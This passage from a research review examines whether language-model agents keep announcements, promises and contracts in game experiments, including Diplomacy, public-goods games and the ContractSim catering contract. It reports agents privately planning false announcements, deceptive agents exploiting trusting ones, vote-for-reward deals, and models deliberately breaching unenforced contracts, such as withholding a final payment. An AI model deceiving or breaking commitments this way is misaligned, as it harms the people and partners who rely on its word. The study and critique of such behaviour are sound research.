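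The Llama groups show that a broken announcement need not be a defection. These agents almost never did what they announced, yet they cooperated in nearly every round. (The draft of the thesis describes them as announcing cheap and ordering expensive, but that would have given them a payoff of only 2.) Their announcements were still informative, since a partner that knew the pattern could have predicted their orders by assuming the opposite.

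The Llama agents do not appear to have gained anything from this. In the El Farol Bar, announcing that one will go might keep others away, but Llama agents nearly always announced that they would go and then stayed at home. They earned about 0, although two of the five could have gone and earned 10 each.

### Accuracy over time

Shi and colleagues distinguish four patterns over the ten rounds. The table gives an example of each, with the percentage of announcements that agents broke.

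| Pattern | Example | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays high | GPT, Diner's Dilemma | 90 | 97 | 100 | 92 |
| Falls quickly | Claude, Diner's Dilemma | 100 | 6 | 22 | 21 |
| Falls gradually | Claude, Tragedy of the Commons | 95 | 76 | 48 | 41 |
| Rises | GPT, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10 | 19 | 36 | 33 |

They correctly describe the quick fall as learning toward honesty, but that description could mislead. Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma earned almost exactly 2 in every round, which means they ordered the expensive dish throughout. After the first round, they mostly stopped announcing the cheap one, which made their announcements more accurate but left nobody better off.

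In the Public Goods game, the rate of broken announcements fell from nearly 100% to below 10% for both GPT and Claude. GPT agents ended up earning 5.03, close to the 5 that players get when nobody gives anything, while Claude agents earned 6.07 out of a possible 7.50. A falling rate can therefore accompany either more cooperation or less, so an evaluation has to report both the rate and the level of cooperation.

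### Groups that mix models

The largest losses came when Shi and colleagues grouped one Llama agent with four agents running on another model. When the Llama agent announced first, it earned 0.02 per round among Claude agents, which earned 2.62 each, and 0.82 among GPT agents, which earned 2.37 each. When it announced last, after receiving all the other announcements, its payoff fell to −0.10 among Claude agents and 0.23 among GPT agents.

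Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to models interpreting announcements differently. In their account, Llama treats an announcement of the cheap dish as a commitment and orders the cheap dish too, whereas Claude and GPT treat it as non-binding and order the expensive one.

The payoffs can be used to check this. If the other four diners all order the expensive dish, Llama gets 2 by ordering it too and −1.80 by ordering the cheap one. Each of the others gets 2 in the first case and 3.20 in the second. The average payoffs of 0.02 for Llama and 2.62 for the Claude agents fit a group in which the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one in about 52% of rounds. The same calculation gives 31% for the GPT group.

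The Claude agents broke only 14% of their announcements in these groups. Since they always ordered the expensive dish, they must have announced it 86% of the time. Llama ordered the cheap dish about half the time even though the others had mostly announced the expensive one, so false announcements can explain only a small part of its losses.

A simpler explanation is that Llama carried over a habit from the all-Llama groups of announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. The Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish, and their orders matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time, so Llama must have announced the expensive dish in about 80% of rounds. It broke 55% of its announcements. Together, these figures imply that it announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one in roughly 43% of rounds. The habit does Llama no harm when four copies of the model share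 it, but it hurts Llama when the other agents always order the expensive dish.

The mismatch account fits the GPT groups better. The GPT agents broke 79% of their announcements, mostly by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, which could well have misled Llama. But Llama ordered the cheap dish less often among these agents than among the mostly truthful Claude agents. If trust in announcements were the main cause, we would expect the opposite.

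The results with two Llama agents and three GPT agents are harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues list average payoffs of 4.38 for Llama and 1.53 for GPT, the reverse of the result with one Llama agent. But according to the thesis, GPT agents still exploited the two Llama agents, only less severely. These two accounts can't both be right, so this condition doesn't support either explanation.

In the El Farol Bar, a single Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 7.40 per round while they earned 0.04. This time, the agent that profited did not take announcements at face value. The Llama agents kept announcing that they would go and then staying at home, which left the bar free for Claude. They lost little when Claude went, since staying at home pays 0 whoever else goes.

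The agents' trust ratings apparently followed the accuracy of the announcements rather than how much the agents gained from each other. The all-Llama groups achieved the best outcome in the Diner's Dilemma, but their average rating was 1.07 out of 5. When one GPT agent joined four Claude agents, all five ordered the expensive dish throughout, yet the Claude agents' average rating of the GPT agent rose from 2.8 in the first half of the game to 4.1 in the second. A lone Llama agent's rating of the Claude agents also rose between the halves, from 2.1 to 3.3, although it was earning almost nothing.

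Shi and colleagues recommend testing the actual combination of models before using it. This is sensible whichever explanation is right, because the problems a Llama agent had when grouped with other models did not appear in the all-Llama groups.

### Whether asking for a plan creates the planning

In the one-shot games, about half of the explanations never mentioned the announcement. In the repeated games, agents often planned a false announcement before making it. Shi attributes this difference to the design, since agents that write their own announcements have to think about what to say and can do so in the planning stage.

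The awareness score depends on what a model mentions in a short explanation, while the premeditation rate compares its plan with its announcement. A model could therefore have a premeditation rate of 100% and still be scored as unaware because it never acknowledges that it is misleading anyone.

One objection is that the experiment's design encourages the gap. The planning prompt has the agent state what action it plans to take and then, separately, what it will say in public. A model may take this as a hint that the two answers should differ. The prompt also stresses that nobody else will see the plan, and the agent rereads its plan before announcing and before acting. At the end of each round, it rates the other players on a scale whose lowest point means that a player "will definitely defect/lie".

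The questions cannot be the only cause, because agents answered the same ones in every game and Claude never broke an announcement in the Weakest Link. They may still have had a considerable effect. A hint in the questions that words and actions should differ could explain why Llama announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one for no apparent strategic reason.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, tested whether planned deception depends on the set-up. In each of 150 games, four agents running on GPT-5.4 had to gather food and water for a shared settlement over ten rounds. Each agent could see events only in its own region, and sending messages was optional. The prompts contained no payoff table and did not mention deception, honesty or strategy. The games produced 6,000 observations, one per agent per round.

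Each agent had a one-sentence goal. In the aligned groups, all four agents had the goal of ensuring that the settlement survived. In the competitive groups, each agent's goal was to finish with more resources than the others. The mixed groups combined these goals with a third, which was to visit all four regions. A message counted as deceptive if it misrepresented what its sender had personally observed.

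The aligned agents deceived most often, in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for competitive agents and 19.31% in the mixed groups. Aligned agents planned their deception in 4.75% of observations and deceived without a plan in 20.10%. For competitive agents, the figures were almost reversed, at 24.65% and 6.15%.

In 61% to 93% of the observations with planned deception, depending on the group, the agent sent no deceptive message because it had decided to withhold something. So even in competitive groups, agents combined a plan to deceive with a deceptive message in fewer than 10% of observations. In the Diner's Dilemma, by comparison, GPT-5.2 agents planned and carried out a false announcement in 96.6% of observations.

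This partly supports the objection. Planned false statements were much rarer when agents could stay silent and were not asked what they would announce. But the experiment also changed the model, the incentives and the definition of deception. It did not count broken announcements of the agents' own future actions, and every agent still had to give a private plan. A more direct test would repeat the Diner's Dilemma without the planning question and compare how often agents announce the cheap dish and then order the expensive one.

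The high rate among aligned agents should also be read with caution, because some of these messages may have been mistakes. An agent whose only goal is the settlement's survival has little reason to mislead the others. Each agent's memory covered only the previous two rounds, which would make it easy to misreport what it had seen earlier. Shi and colleagues found that fabricated claims were two to seven times as common in the late rounds as in the early ones, as the settlement's supplies ran down. This increase could reflect deception under pressure or agents losing track of what they knew.

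### How agents respond to what others announce

A non-binding announcement can still change how agents play. Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, had pairs of small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In half of the conditions, players exchanged a one-sentence message before each choice. The prompt told them that messages were not binding and that they should treat the other player's statements with caution.

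Lore and Heydari ran 100 games for each model under each of six descriptions of the game and calculated the share of players who cooperated in each round. They then measured how far these shares were from a smooth curve. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B playing a business version of the game, the typical distance fell from 41 percentage points without messages to less than half a point with them. Cooperation became steadier with messages in all but a few combinations of model and description.

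A population that always defects is perfectly steady, whether or not its agents keep their word. The measure would help predict the average over many games, but it would be of little use to a single agent deciding whether to believe the message it has just received.

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, looked at how models react when another player's announcements are always false. Four players played a stag hunt for five rounds. If all four hunted stag, each earned 10. Otherwise, stag hunters earned nothing, while a player who hunted hare always earned 3. Before choosing, each player sent one word to the others. In one condition, one of the four models was replaced by a short script that always sent "stag" and always hunted hare.

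A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by lying, and Aumann's objection doesn't apply. The scripted agent is more like a saboteur or a faulty program than a selfish player.

The other three players hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round. That fell to 43% in the second round, after they saw the scripted agent break its word. Over all five rounds they hunted stag about 50% of the time, even though doing so yields nothing as long as one player always hunts hare.

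In response, Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 switched to hunting hare for good in every game, whereas Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B usually went back to hunting stag at some point. The models that switched for good earned 2.42 per round, and the others earned 0.45. In the fifth round of one game, Qwen wrote that a player had hunted hare every time, but it still hunted stag because the repeated cooperative words "might indicate a growing trust among the players".

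These results are better evidence than those from the shared bill that models respond differently to announcements, because the false signal was the same in every game and some models discounted it while others kept responding to it. This difference may not be a fixed trait of each model. GPT-4o switched permanently in every game in groups of four, but in fewer than half of the games in groups of five or six. El Mir and colleagues ran only 20 games per condition, and they note that their set-up cannot separate the effects of training, size and design.

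They also tried a version in which all four players were language models but each saw messages from only two neighbours. The whole group hunted stag in 5% of rounds when the prompt disclosed this restriction, and in every round when it did not. El Mir and colleagues suggest that players who know some messages are hidden worry about what the unseen players intend. But the prompt that disclosed the restriction also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said, followed by the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" That question may by itself have caused much of the drop in cooperation.

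## Language models that make promises in open conversation

A one-word announcement such as "stag" is easy to check because the word names the action. In open conversation, agents phrase their own commitments, so anyone checking them must first decide which sentences are promises. "I will not move into Burgundy this turn" is clearly a promise, but "let's keep the peace" may be only a suggestion, and whether it commits anyone depends partly on the reply. The checker must then match each promise to an action, which takes judgement if the promise names no amount or date. A reported rate of broken promises therefore depends on how it was measured as well as on how the agents behaved.

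Much of the research uses the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for supply centres on a map of Europe. Before each move they negotiate in private, then submit orders for their armies and fleets at the same time, and nothing binds them to what they agreed. A unit can support another player's attack, so players need each other's help, but only one can win outright.

### Diplomacy agents in 2022

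Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, avoided having to interpret messages by having agents negotiate formal contracts instead of talking. A contract between two players listed the actions each was allowed to take next turn, and any other action was a breach. One protocol only let players agree to leave each other's territory alone, while another had them agree on the exact moves each would make. When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not.

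The researchers then let agents break contracts. A cheat that chose its best move on the assumption that its partners would keep their side won two to three times as often as agents that always kept theirs. One defence was to stop negotiating with any player that had broken a contract. A stronger defence was to punish the cheat by choosing moves that maximised the agent's own chance of winning minus the cheat's. When most players did this, they won more often than the cheats.

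Kramár and colleagues also tuned a cheating agent to play against six sanctioning agents. It kept its contracts until the immediate gain from a breach was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate much. The best version kept at least 99.7% of its contracts and won only 1% to 2% more often than the sanctioning agents. In games where it broke a contract, the first breach came on average around turn 82 of 101 under one protocol and turn 93 of 110 under the other. A nearly perfect record is therefore weak evidence of what an agent will do when it has the most to gain from a breach. Sanctioning also hurts the agent that does it, so agents have some incentive to stop.

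Meta's agent Cicero negotiated with people in ordinary language. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered it in 40 online games, where it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. A planning program chose Cicero's moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit them. Experts judged 93% of these messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% when the language model was not given the plan. According to Meta, filters then removed messages that did not fit.

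Cicero recomputed its plan every time it sent or received a message, and played the latest version. It could therefore tell one player the truth about its plan, then change the plan after hearing from another. Tying messages to the current plan makes them honest forecasts, but they would work as promises only if the planner also gave weight to what Cicero had already said.

### Two judges for free-form promises

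Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had general-purpose language models play Diplomacy without special training. To measure whether the models kept promises, the researchers tracked four of them, each playing France in eight games. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o served as judges. The first identified promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types. If it found several candidates, the researchers selected the one to which it gave the highest confidence. The second compared the promise with France's next orders and judged whether France had kept it.

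The table gives the percentage of promises that the judge counted as broken.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Mistral Small | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

Defence promises include non-aggression pacts, and neutrality promises are promises to stay out of a conflict. Across all types, the average rate of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini to 51.2% for Kimi. Part of the difference comes from what the models promised. Nearly half of Kimi's promises were to attack together, which every model usually failed to do. If Kimi had made the same mix of promises as Qwen3, its rate would have been about 47%, compared with 44% for Qwen3.

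Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that these promises are harder to carry out, so some of the apparent betrayals are probably mistakes. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, but supporting an ally takes one exact order. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and the prompt did not list the possible supports for other players' units, so the models had to work those out.

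Other broken promises may be memory failures. An agent does not see the full conversation when it writes its orders, so it relies on a summary it wrote after negotiating. The summary is supposed to include the moves the agent has agreed to and whether it intends to make them. Comparing these summaries with the orders would help separate planned breaches from forgotten promises.

### How a judge can err

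The extracting judge's instructions count "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements. If France proposes a joint attack and drops the idea after the other player declines, the judges may therefore record a broken promise. They may also record one when a partner never met the condition of a conditional promise, since the instructions for judging breaches do not mention that case. One remedy is to record how partners respond. In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model label Diplomacy conversations for six features, including whether a proposal was accepted.

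Checking only the next orders also misses later breaches. In one game, Kimi demanded that Italy withdraw two armies in return for peace. Italy complied, and Kimi invaded about a year and a half later in game time. This gap is serious because the tuned cheat in Kramár and colleagues' experiments also waited until late in the game to break its agreements.

To check reliability, Duffy and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 50 messages at three randomness settings. The runs agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). This measures only GPT-4o's consistency, since the three runs could all make the same mistake.

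Even random errors distort the results. If the true rate of broken promises is *b* and the judge gets a fraction *e* of both kept and broken promises wrong, the measured rate is

*b*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *b*)*e*.

With an error rate of 10%, Gemini's 10.4% for neutrality promises would correspond to a true rate of only 0.5%, and its 65.8% for support promises to about 70%. Such errors pull every rate towards 50%, which makes the most reliable behaviour look much worse than it is. The sample is also small, at eight games per model, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the gap between types of promise.

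In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a better check, comparing their judge with three experts on 128 messages. They studied style by labelling messages for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Three small models each wrote replies in 1,000 situations from human games. All three fell short of people in sharing personal thoughts and offering reassurance. Further training on 18,420 turns of successful human negotiation brought the models' style closer to people's.

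Li and colleagues did not compare messages with orders, so their results do not show whether the models kept their word. Training a model to negotiate like a successful person could make its promises more believable without making them more reliable.

### Promises about money, with and without a manager

Promises about amounts leave less to interpretation. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play 20 rounds of the Public Goods game. This time each agent had 20 tokens per round and contributions were multiplied by 1.6, so an agent got back only 0.32 of each token it gave. The prompt told agents to maximise their own earnings.

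The table shows what happened in groups of identical models without messages or a manager.

| Model | Rounds with any contribution | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 9.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 8.44 |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 1.52 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0 |

Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation, which is why Claude scores 100% for giving half its tokens.

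The paper describes Qwen as a liar because it broke 19 of 143 explicit promises (13.3%). Those promises come from all the experiments together. The paper reports them next to the results above, but agents in those groups could not send messages. When agents could talk but had no manager, between 20% and 34% of Qwen's messages containing a promise counted as deceptive. These percentages include vague promises, which a classifier converted into numbers. It might treat "I believe in cooperation" as a promise of 17.5 tokens, so an agent that said this and gave 10 would count as lying.

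The paper calls Grok, by contrast, an "honest defector", with deceptive statements in only 0.9% of cases. Grok agents contributed in 95% of rounds when they could talk, and they could not say anything in the silent groups, so the label does not mean that they openly refused to contribute.

In other groups, one agent was a manager that saw what each agent gave and could spend up to 10 tokens a round on fines and another 10 on rewards. Each token lowered or raised the recipient's payoff by 3. Under a manager, Grok agents contributed in every round and Qwen agents in 56% to 76% of rounds. Seyedin and colleagues credit enforcement with the rise from 16% and 0%, but the groups with managers could also talk. Talk alone raised Qwen to 62% and Grok to nearly 100%, so the manager may have added little.

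Mixed groups give a fairer comparison because they could talk with or without a manager. With an elected manager, groups of five different models contributed in at least 99% of cases. Without one, cooperation was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in every mix that included Qwen, and half a point lower in the mix that did not. Enforcement therefore seems to help most when a group includes an agent that will not cooperate without it.

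All these figures are rough, because Seyedin and colleagues ran five trials per condition and give no measure of variation. Gemini agents without messages or a manager contributed in 96% of rounds in one experiment and 55.5% in another, although the conditions appear to be the same. Small changes, such as the rise in GPT-4o's deception rate from 0% to 2.4% when fines became anonymous, could easily be due to chance.

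Agents were much less reliable when they traded favours. Candidates for manager could privately offer rewards for votes, and most models did so more often when the job came with a salary. The parties carried out only 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from start to finish. Voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%. Unlike a public promise to contribute, these deals required both sides to act, and the rest of the group could not see who had broken them.

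### When a breach may be an accident

An agent that has broken a promise can make a new one. Its partner then has to judge whether the breach was deliberate and whether the new promise predicts anything. Suppose noise reverses one action in ten, and the partner means to cooperate with probability *c*. The chance that an observed defection was an accident is

0.1*c* / (0.1*c* + 0.9(1 − *c*)).

This is one half if *c* is 0.9 and one tenth if *c* is 0.5, so the same defection should count much less against a partner with a good record.

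*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested this level of noise in a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma. All players ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, with prompts that made them neutral, benevolent or deceptive. After choosing an action, each agent could write one sentence, which its partner read before the next round.

Messages from neutral and benevolent agents predicted their next action, supplying about 0.5 bits of information beyond what the last actions revealed. A choice between two actions has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so the messages removed at least half of what remained. Deceptive agents' messages supplied 0.02 bits. Neutral agents broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, benevolent agents broke none, and deceptive agents broke 84%. The prompts assigned these characters, so the figures measure how well Gemma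 follows such instructions, not how honest agents usually are.

Messages also helped neutral agents return to cooperation after both players had defected, raising the chance from 9% to 22%. Tirapongprasert and colleagues infer that messages let partners distinguish accidents from exploitation, but they did not test this directly by comparing how partners respond to accidental and deliberate defections. In their main example, an agent says that it is playing Defect but hopes "we can both cooperate moving forward", and both players then return to cooperation. The agent doesn't claim that its defection was an accident, so proposing cooperation may be enough to restore it.

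Partners would have found it hard to tell from a deceptive agent's messages when it had broken a promise by accident. Noise had reversed a real intention to cooperate in only 25 of the 1,261 rounds in which such an agent had pledged cooperation. A classifier using the messages was only somewhat better than chance at distinguishing these 25 from the lies. A classifier using the model's internal activity separated them perfectly, but that activity came from the point where the model was stating its choice, so the classifier may simply have detected the choice itself. Partners would not normally have access to this activity.

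In the two-player game, an agent can respond to a liar by defecting, but this is harder in a group. In a second game, four agents each chose between harvesting apples and cleaning up the pollution that would otherwise destroy the crop. When the agents could exchange messages, the earnings of a deceptive agent among three benevolent ones rose from 3.76 to 7.13 per round, while the others' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. In 43% of the rounds in which deceptive agents harvested, they had pledged to clean. The others could not retaliate by refusing to clean without losing the apples themselves.

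### Apologies and compensation

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of identical models the result of a Prisoner's Dilemma round and let each decide whether to apologise. Both players saw any apologies and then chose their next action. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also compensate its partner by taking over some of the partner's penalty points.

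The table covers cases where one agent defected against a cooperator and then apologised. The two middle columns come from the experiment without compensation, and the last two from the experiment with it.

| Model | Apologiser cooperates next | Partner cooperates next | Both cooperate after payment | Both cooperate after apology alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 29 | Only one case |
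| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 1 of 30 | No cases |

An apology was a good sign that GPT-5.5 and Gemini would cooperate, but a poor sign that Mistral would. Claude cooperated more often when it apologised for such a defection than when it did not (73% against 41%). After both players had defected, Mistral cooperated 49% of the time when it apologised and 94% when it did not, so a partner that took its apology as a promise to cooperate would have done worse than one that ignored it.

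Payment did not make apologies more reliable in general. Gemini agents cooperated in all 30 cases whether or not they had paid, yet their partners cooperated every time after a payment and rarely without one. The partners apparently treated payment as a sign of good intentions. Claude agents that paid cooperated in only 5 of 14 cases. Compensation for the last round does not change the payoffs of the next, so it gives the payer no new incentive to cooperate. A payment contract does change those payoffs, because a player has to pay only if it defects.

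The agents chose when to apologise and pay, so these comparisons do not establish the effects of apologies or payments. Ufeoshi and colleagues also supplied the earlier defection and observed only one further move. An agent that had itself chosen to defect, or that expected many more rounds, might behave differently.

Some broken promises in this experiment may have been misunderstandings of the game. Option A was defection and option B was cooperation, but after both players had cooperated in one round, one Claude agent proposed "cooperating with mutual OptionA" to reduce both players' penalties. Both then chose option A. The promise would count as broken if judged by the word "cooperating", but as kept if judged by the option it named.

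## Language models performing contracts that nobody enforces

Under a contract that runs for several weeks, each side acts many times, sees how the other has behaved, and may find that keeping its word costs more than expected. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues built ContractSim to test language models in this situation. Two agents negotiate a supply contract in ordinary language, then decide each week how far to carry it out. Nothing forces them to carry it out, whereas in the board game of Wyse and colleagues, software transfers the chips.

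In the main setting, a customer with 200 dollars orders pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer that starts with 20 or 40 dollars. The customer chooses how much to pay in weeks 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. In the five weeks between, the caterer buys ingredients and delivers dishes. In the most uncertain versions, ingredient prices vary, up to half of an ingredient order may fail to arrive, and stored ingredients spoil. Only the caterer sees these changes and losses. Once the two have agreed on a contract, they cannot talk, renegotiate or refund money.

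### How a text becomes a constraint

A language model extracts the prices, quantities, payment dates and special clauses from the contract. These terms define a function *C* for measuring breaches. It takes the full record of a game, τ, and returns 1 if both sides met every term and 0 otherwise.

Even a careful caterer can have bad luck, so Sajja and colleagues do not require certainty. If π is the pair of strategies that the players follow, the pair complies with the contract when

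P(*C*(τ) = 1 | π) ≥ 0.95.

If a contract requires large deliveries from a caterer with little cash, there may be no pair of strategies that reaches 0.95, however honest the players are.

A contract is contingent if its terms depend on what happens. ContractSim recognises four such clauses. *Substitution* lets extra portions of one dish replace another, *rollover* adds a shortfall to the next delivery, *payment deduction* lets the customer subtract the value of missing dishes from the next payment, and *termination* lets one side stop after the other breaches the contract. A contract is incomplete if it leaves open what a party should do in some situation, such as when a delivery becomes impossible.

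The models' partners in the second stage were three computed reference players:

- The *rational complier* earns as much as it can within the contract. As a customer, it makes every scheduled payment. As a caterer, it plans backwards from the last delivery and picks the most profitable order of ingredients that keeps the chance of meeting the contract at 95% or more. If no order does, it picks the safest one.
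- The *rational exploiter* is meant to do as well as possible against a partner that always complies. It pays nothing, or delivers nothing, from the start.
- The *rational conditional complier* behaves like the complier until the other side breaches, and then stops for good. This is the trigger strategy applied within a single contract.

### Agreements that leave one side worse off

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in all nine pairings, three times in each of six environments, and 159 of the 162 negotiations ended in agreement. Sajja and colleagues then calculated what each side could expect to earn if both complied conditionally. By this measure, 84.9% of the contracts benefited both sides. In the rest, at least one side accepted a contract that was worse for it than no agreement.

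The bad deals were concentrated in the two most uncertain environments. In the harder of these, where the dishes were worth less and the caterer had only 20 dollars, contracts benefited both sides on average in just three of the nine pairings. A simple program did better there. It started with a high target, lowered it as the deadline approached, and accepted any offer that met it. The program had no more information than the models, so hidden information alone cannot explain the models' poor deals.

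The models wrote no contingency clauses into their contracts unless the prompt suggested it. People also leave gaps in contracts. *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract*, a commentary from the think tank AEI, describes research by Corrao, Flynn and Sastry that explains vague contracts as a compromise between the cost of drafting precise terms and the cost of proving a breach later. Those costs explain little here, because the models had 50 rounds to negotiate and did not have to prove a breach in court. The models did add contingency clauses when prompted, but this hardly made the contracts easier to satisfy, so they apparently could not identify which clauses would help.

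### Breaches against a partner that complies

Sajja and colleagues generated the 180 contracts for the second stage themselves, so that poor negotiating would not affect the results. The table covers games against the conditional complier and counts a breach only if the partner had not already breached. The customer's payoff includes whatever remains of its 200 dollars.

| Role | Player | Games with a breach | Average payoff | Deliberate breaches |
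|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 347.1 | 89.6% |
| Customer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 355.8 | 96.3% |
| Customer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 366.1 | 94.9% |
| Customer | Conditional complier | 0% | 343.8 | |
| Caterer | Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 53.9 | 89.3% |
| Caterer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 40.7 | 27.6% |
| Caterer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 54.7 | 50.0% |
| Caterer | Conditional complier | 2.8% | 49.0 | |

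A model's reliability in one role was a poor predictor of its reliability in the other. Claude was the most reliable customer and the least reliable caterer. GPT typically paid until the caterer had delivered everything, then withheld the last payment. It met 83% of its payment obligations while its partner was complying, which is consistent with making five payments out of six.

### Why the last payment is the weak point

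In one contract, the caterer must deliver two of each dish in each of the five delivery weeks. A week's dishes are worth 70 dollars to the customer, and their ingredients cost the caterer about 24 dollars at average prices if nothing goes missing. The customer owes 180 dollars, in payments of 62, 68, 12, 31, 1 and 6. If both sides perform, the customer gains 170 dollars and the caterer about 60.

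The table gives what a player gains by stopping in a given week, assuming that the other side then stops too.

| Week | Player | Saves | Loses | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer | 180 | 350 | −170 |
| 2 | Caterer | 120 | 118 | 2 |
| 3 | Customer | 118 | 280 | −162 |
| 4 | Caterer | 96 | 50 | 46 |
| 5 | Customer | 50 | 210 | −160 |
| 6 | Caterer | 72 | 38 | 34 |
| 7 | Customer | 38 | 140 | −102 |
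| 8 | Caterer | 48 | 7 | 41 |
| 9 | Customer | 7 | 70 | −63 |
| 10 | Caterer | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| 11 | Customer | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Up to week 9, the customer loses by stopping payment because the caterer can still withhold dishes. In week 11, the caterer has no dishes left to withhold, so its right to end the contract after a breach is worthless, and the customer gains by keeping the last payment, whatever its size.

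Changing the payment schedule does not solve this. If the customer pays everything in advance, the caterer gains by skipping the last delivery. If some of the money is due after the last delivery, the customer gains by keeping it. If both sides foresee this, cooperation unravels from the last week back to the first, as in a repeated game with a known last round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves that this unraveling occurs in a game where players can give up some of their own payoff to help each other.

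The caterer in this contract gains by leaving in any week, because the customer pays most of the price early. Across all 180 contracts, a caterer that took the conditional complier's first payment and delivered nothing earned 56.3 dollars on average, compared with 49.0 for performing, although the gap is less than two standard errors. In a transcript from Sajja and colleagues, a Claude caterer delivers until the remaining payments no longer cover its ingredients, then deliberately breaches the contract.

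Multi-agent systems researchers have long looked for ways to trade without enforcement, as Sandholm and Lesser did in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems* (1995). One method splits the exchange into steps so small that each side has more to gain from completing the deal than from leaving with what it has. That reduces the amount at risk at the end, but someone still has to make the last move. A caterer with 20 dollars also needs some of its payment in advance.

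Hiding which round is last can help sustain cooperation in other games. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a 15-round Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing its length, and average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% throughout. In a contract with payment dates, however, the parties know which payment is last.

Models differ widely in how they behave when they know which round is last. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in ten-round games. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 56% to 57% of the time in round 10, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. The smaller models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* showed no such drop, apparently because they do not reason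 backwards from the end. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily safer to trust with a last payment.

### Whether the contracts were too hard

Sajja and colleagues reject inability to deliver as the main reason caterers breach. Breach rates stayed high as the calculated chance of satisfying the contract rose from 55% to 95%, and when the researchers added contingency clauses.

That comparison combines customers with caterers, and performing was never difficult for customers. The reference customer made every payment it owed to a complying caterer, and the models could have done the same. The reference caterer's failure rate, only 2.8% of games, is better evidence about caterers. We would expect more failures with satisfaction probabilities as low as 55%, so the random events, which all came from a single seed, were probably favourable. As things turned out, a caterer that planned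 well could have performed nearly every contract.

Planning well is difficult, though. For the last column of the first table, Claude Opus 5.5 read the models' reasoning and classified each breach as deliberate, a planning failure or a misreading of the terms. It attributed 65.5% of Gemini's breaches as a caterer to planning failures, such as running out of ingredients, compared with 31.8% of GPT's and 9.3% of Claude's. These labels are rough, since Opus assigned them in a single pass and had no usable reasoning for 63 of GPT's 162 breaches as a customer. Still, they suggest that the main risk with a Gemini caterer is poor planning, while with a Claude caterer it is deliberate breach.

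### Telling the models not to breach

Sajja and colleagues reran the games with one extra instruction. One version told the model to avoid unilateral violations and to plan ahead so it would not be forced into any. Another said the game was repeated and that the model might lose future contracts with the same partner if it violated one. With instructions like these, breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Telling the model only to plan ahead under uncertainty had no significant effect, which is further evidence that most breaches were not accidents.

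The statement about future contracts should work on a selfish player. Sajja and colleagues apply the trigger strategy from one contract to the next, and a player then does best to comply if the probability δ of another contract satisfies

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*),

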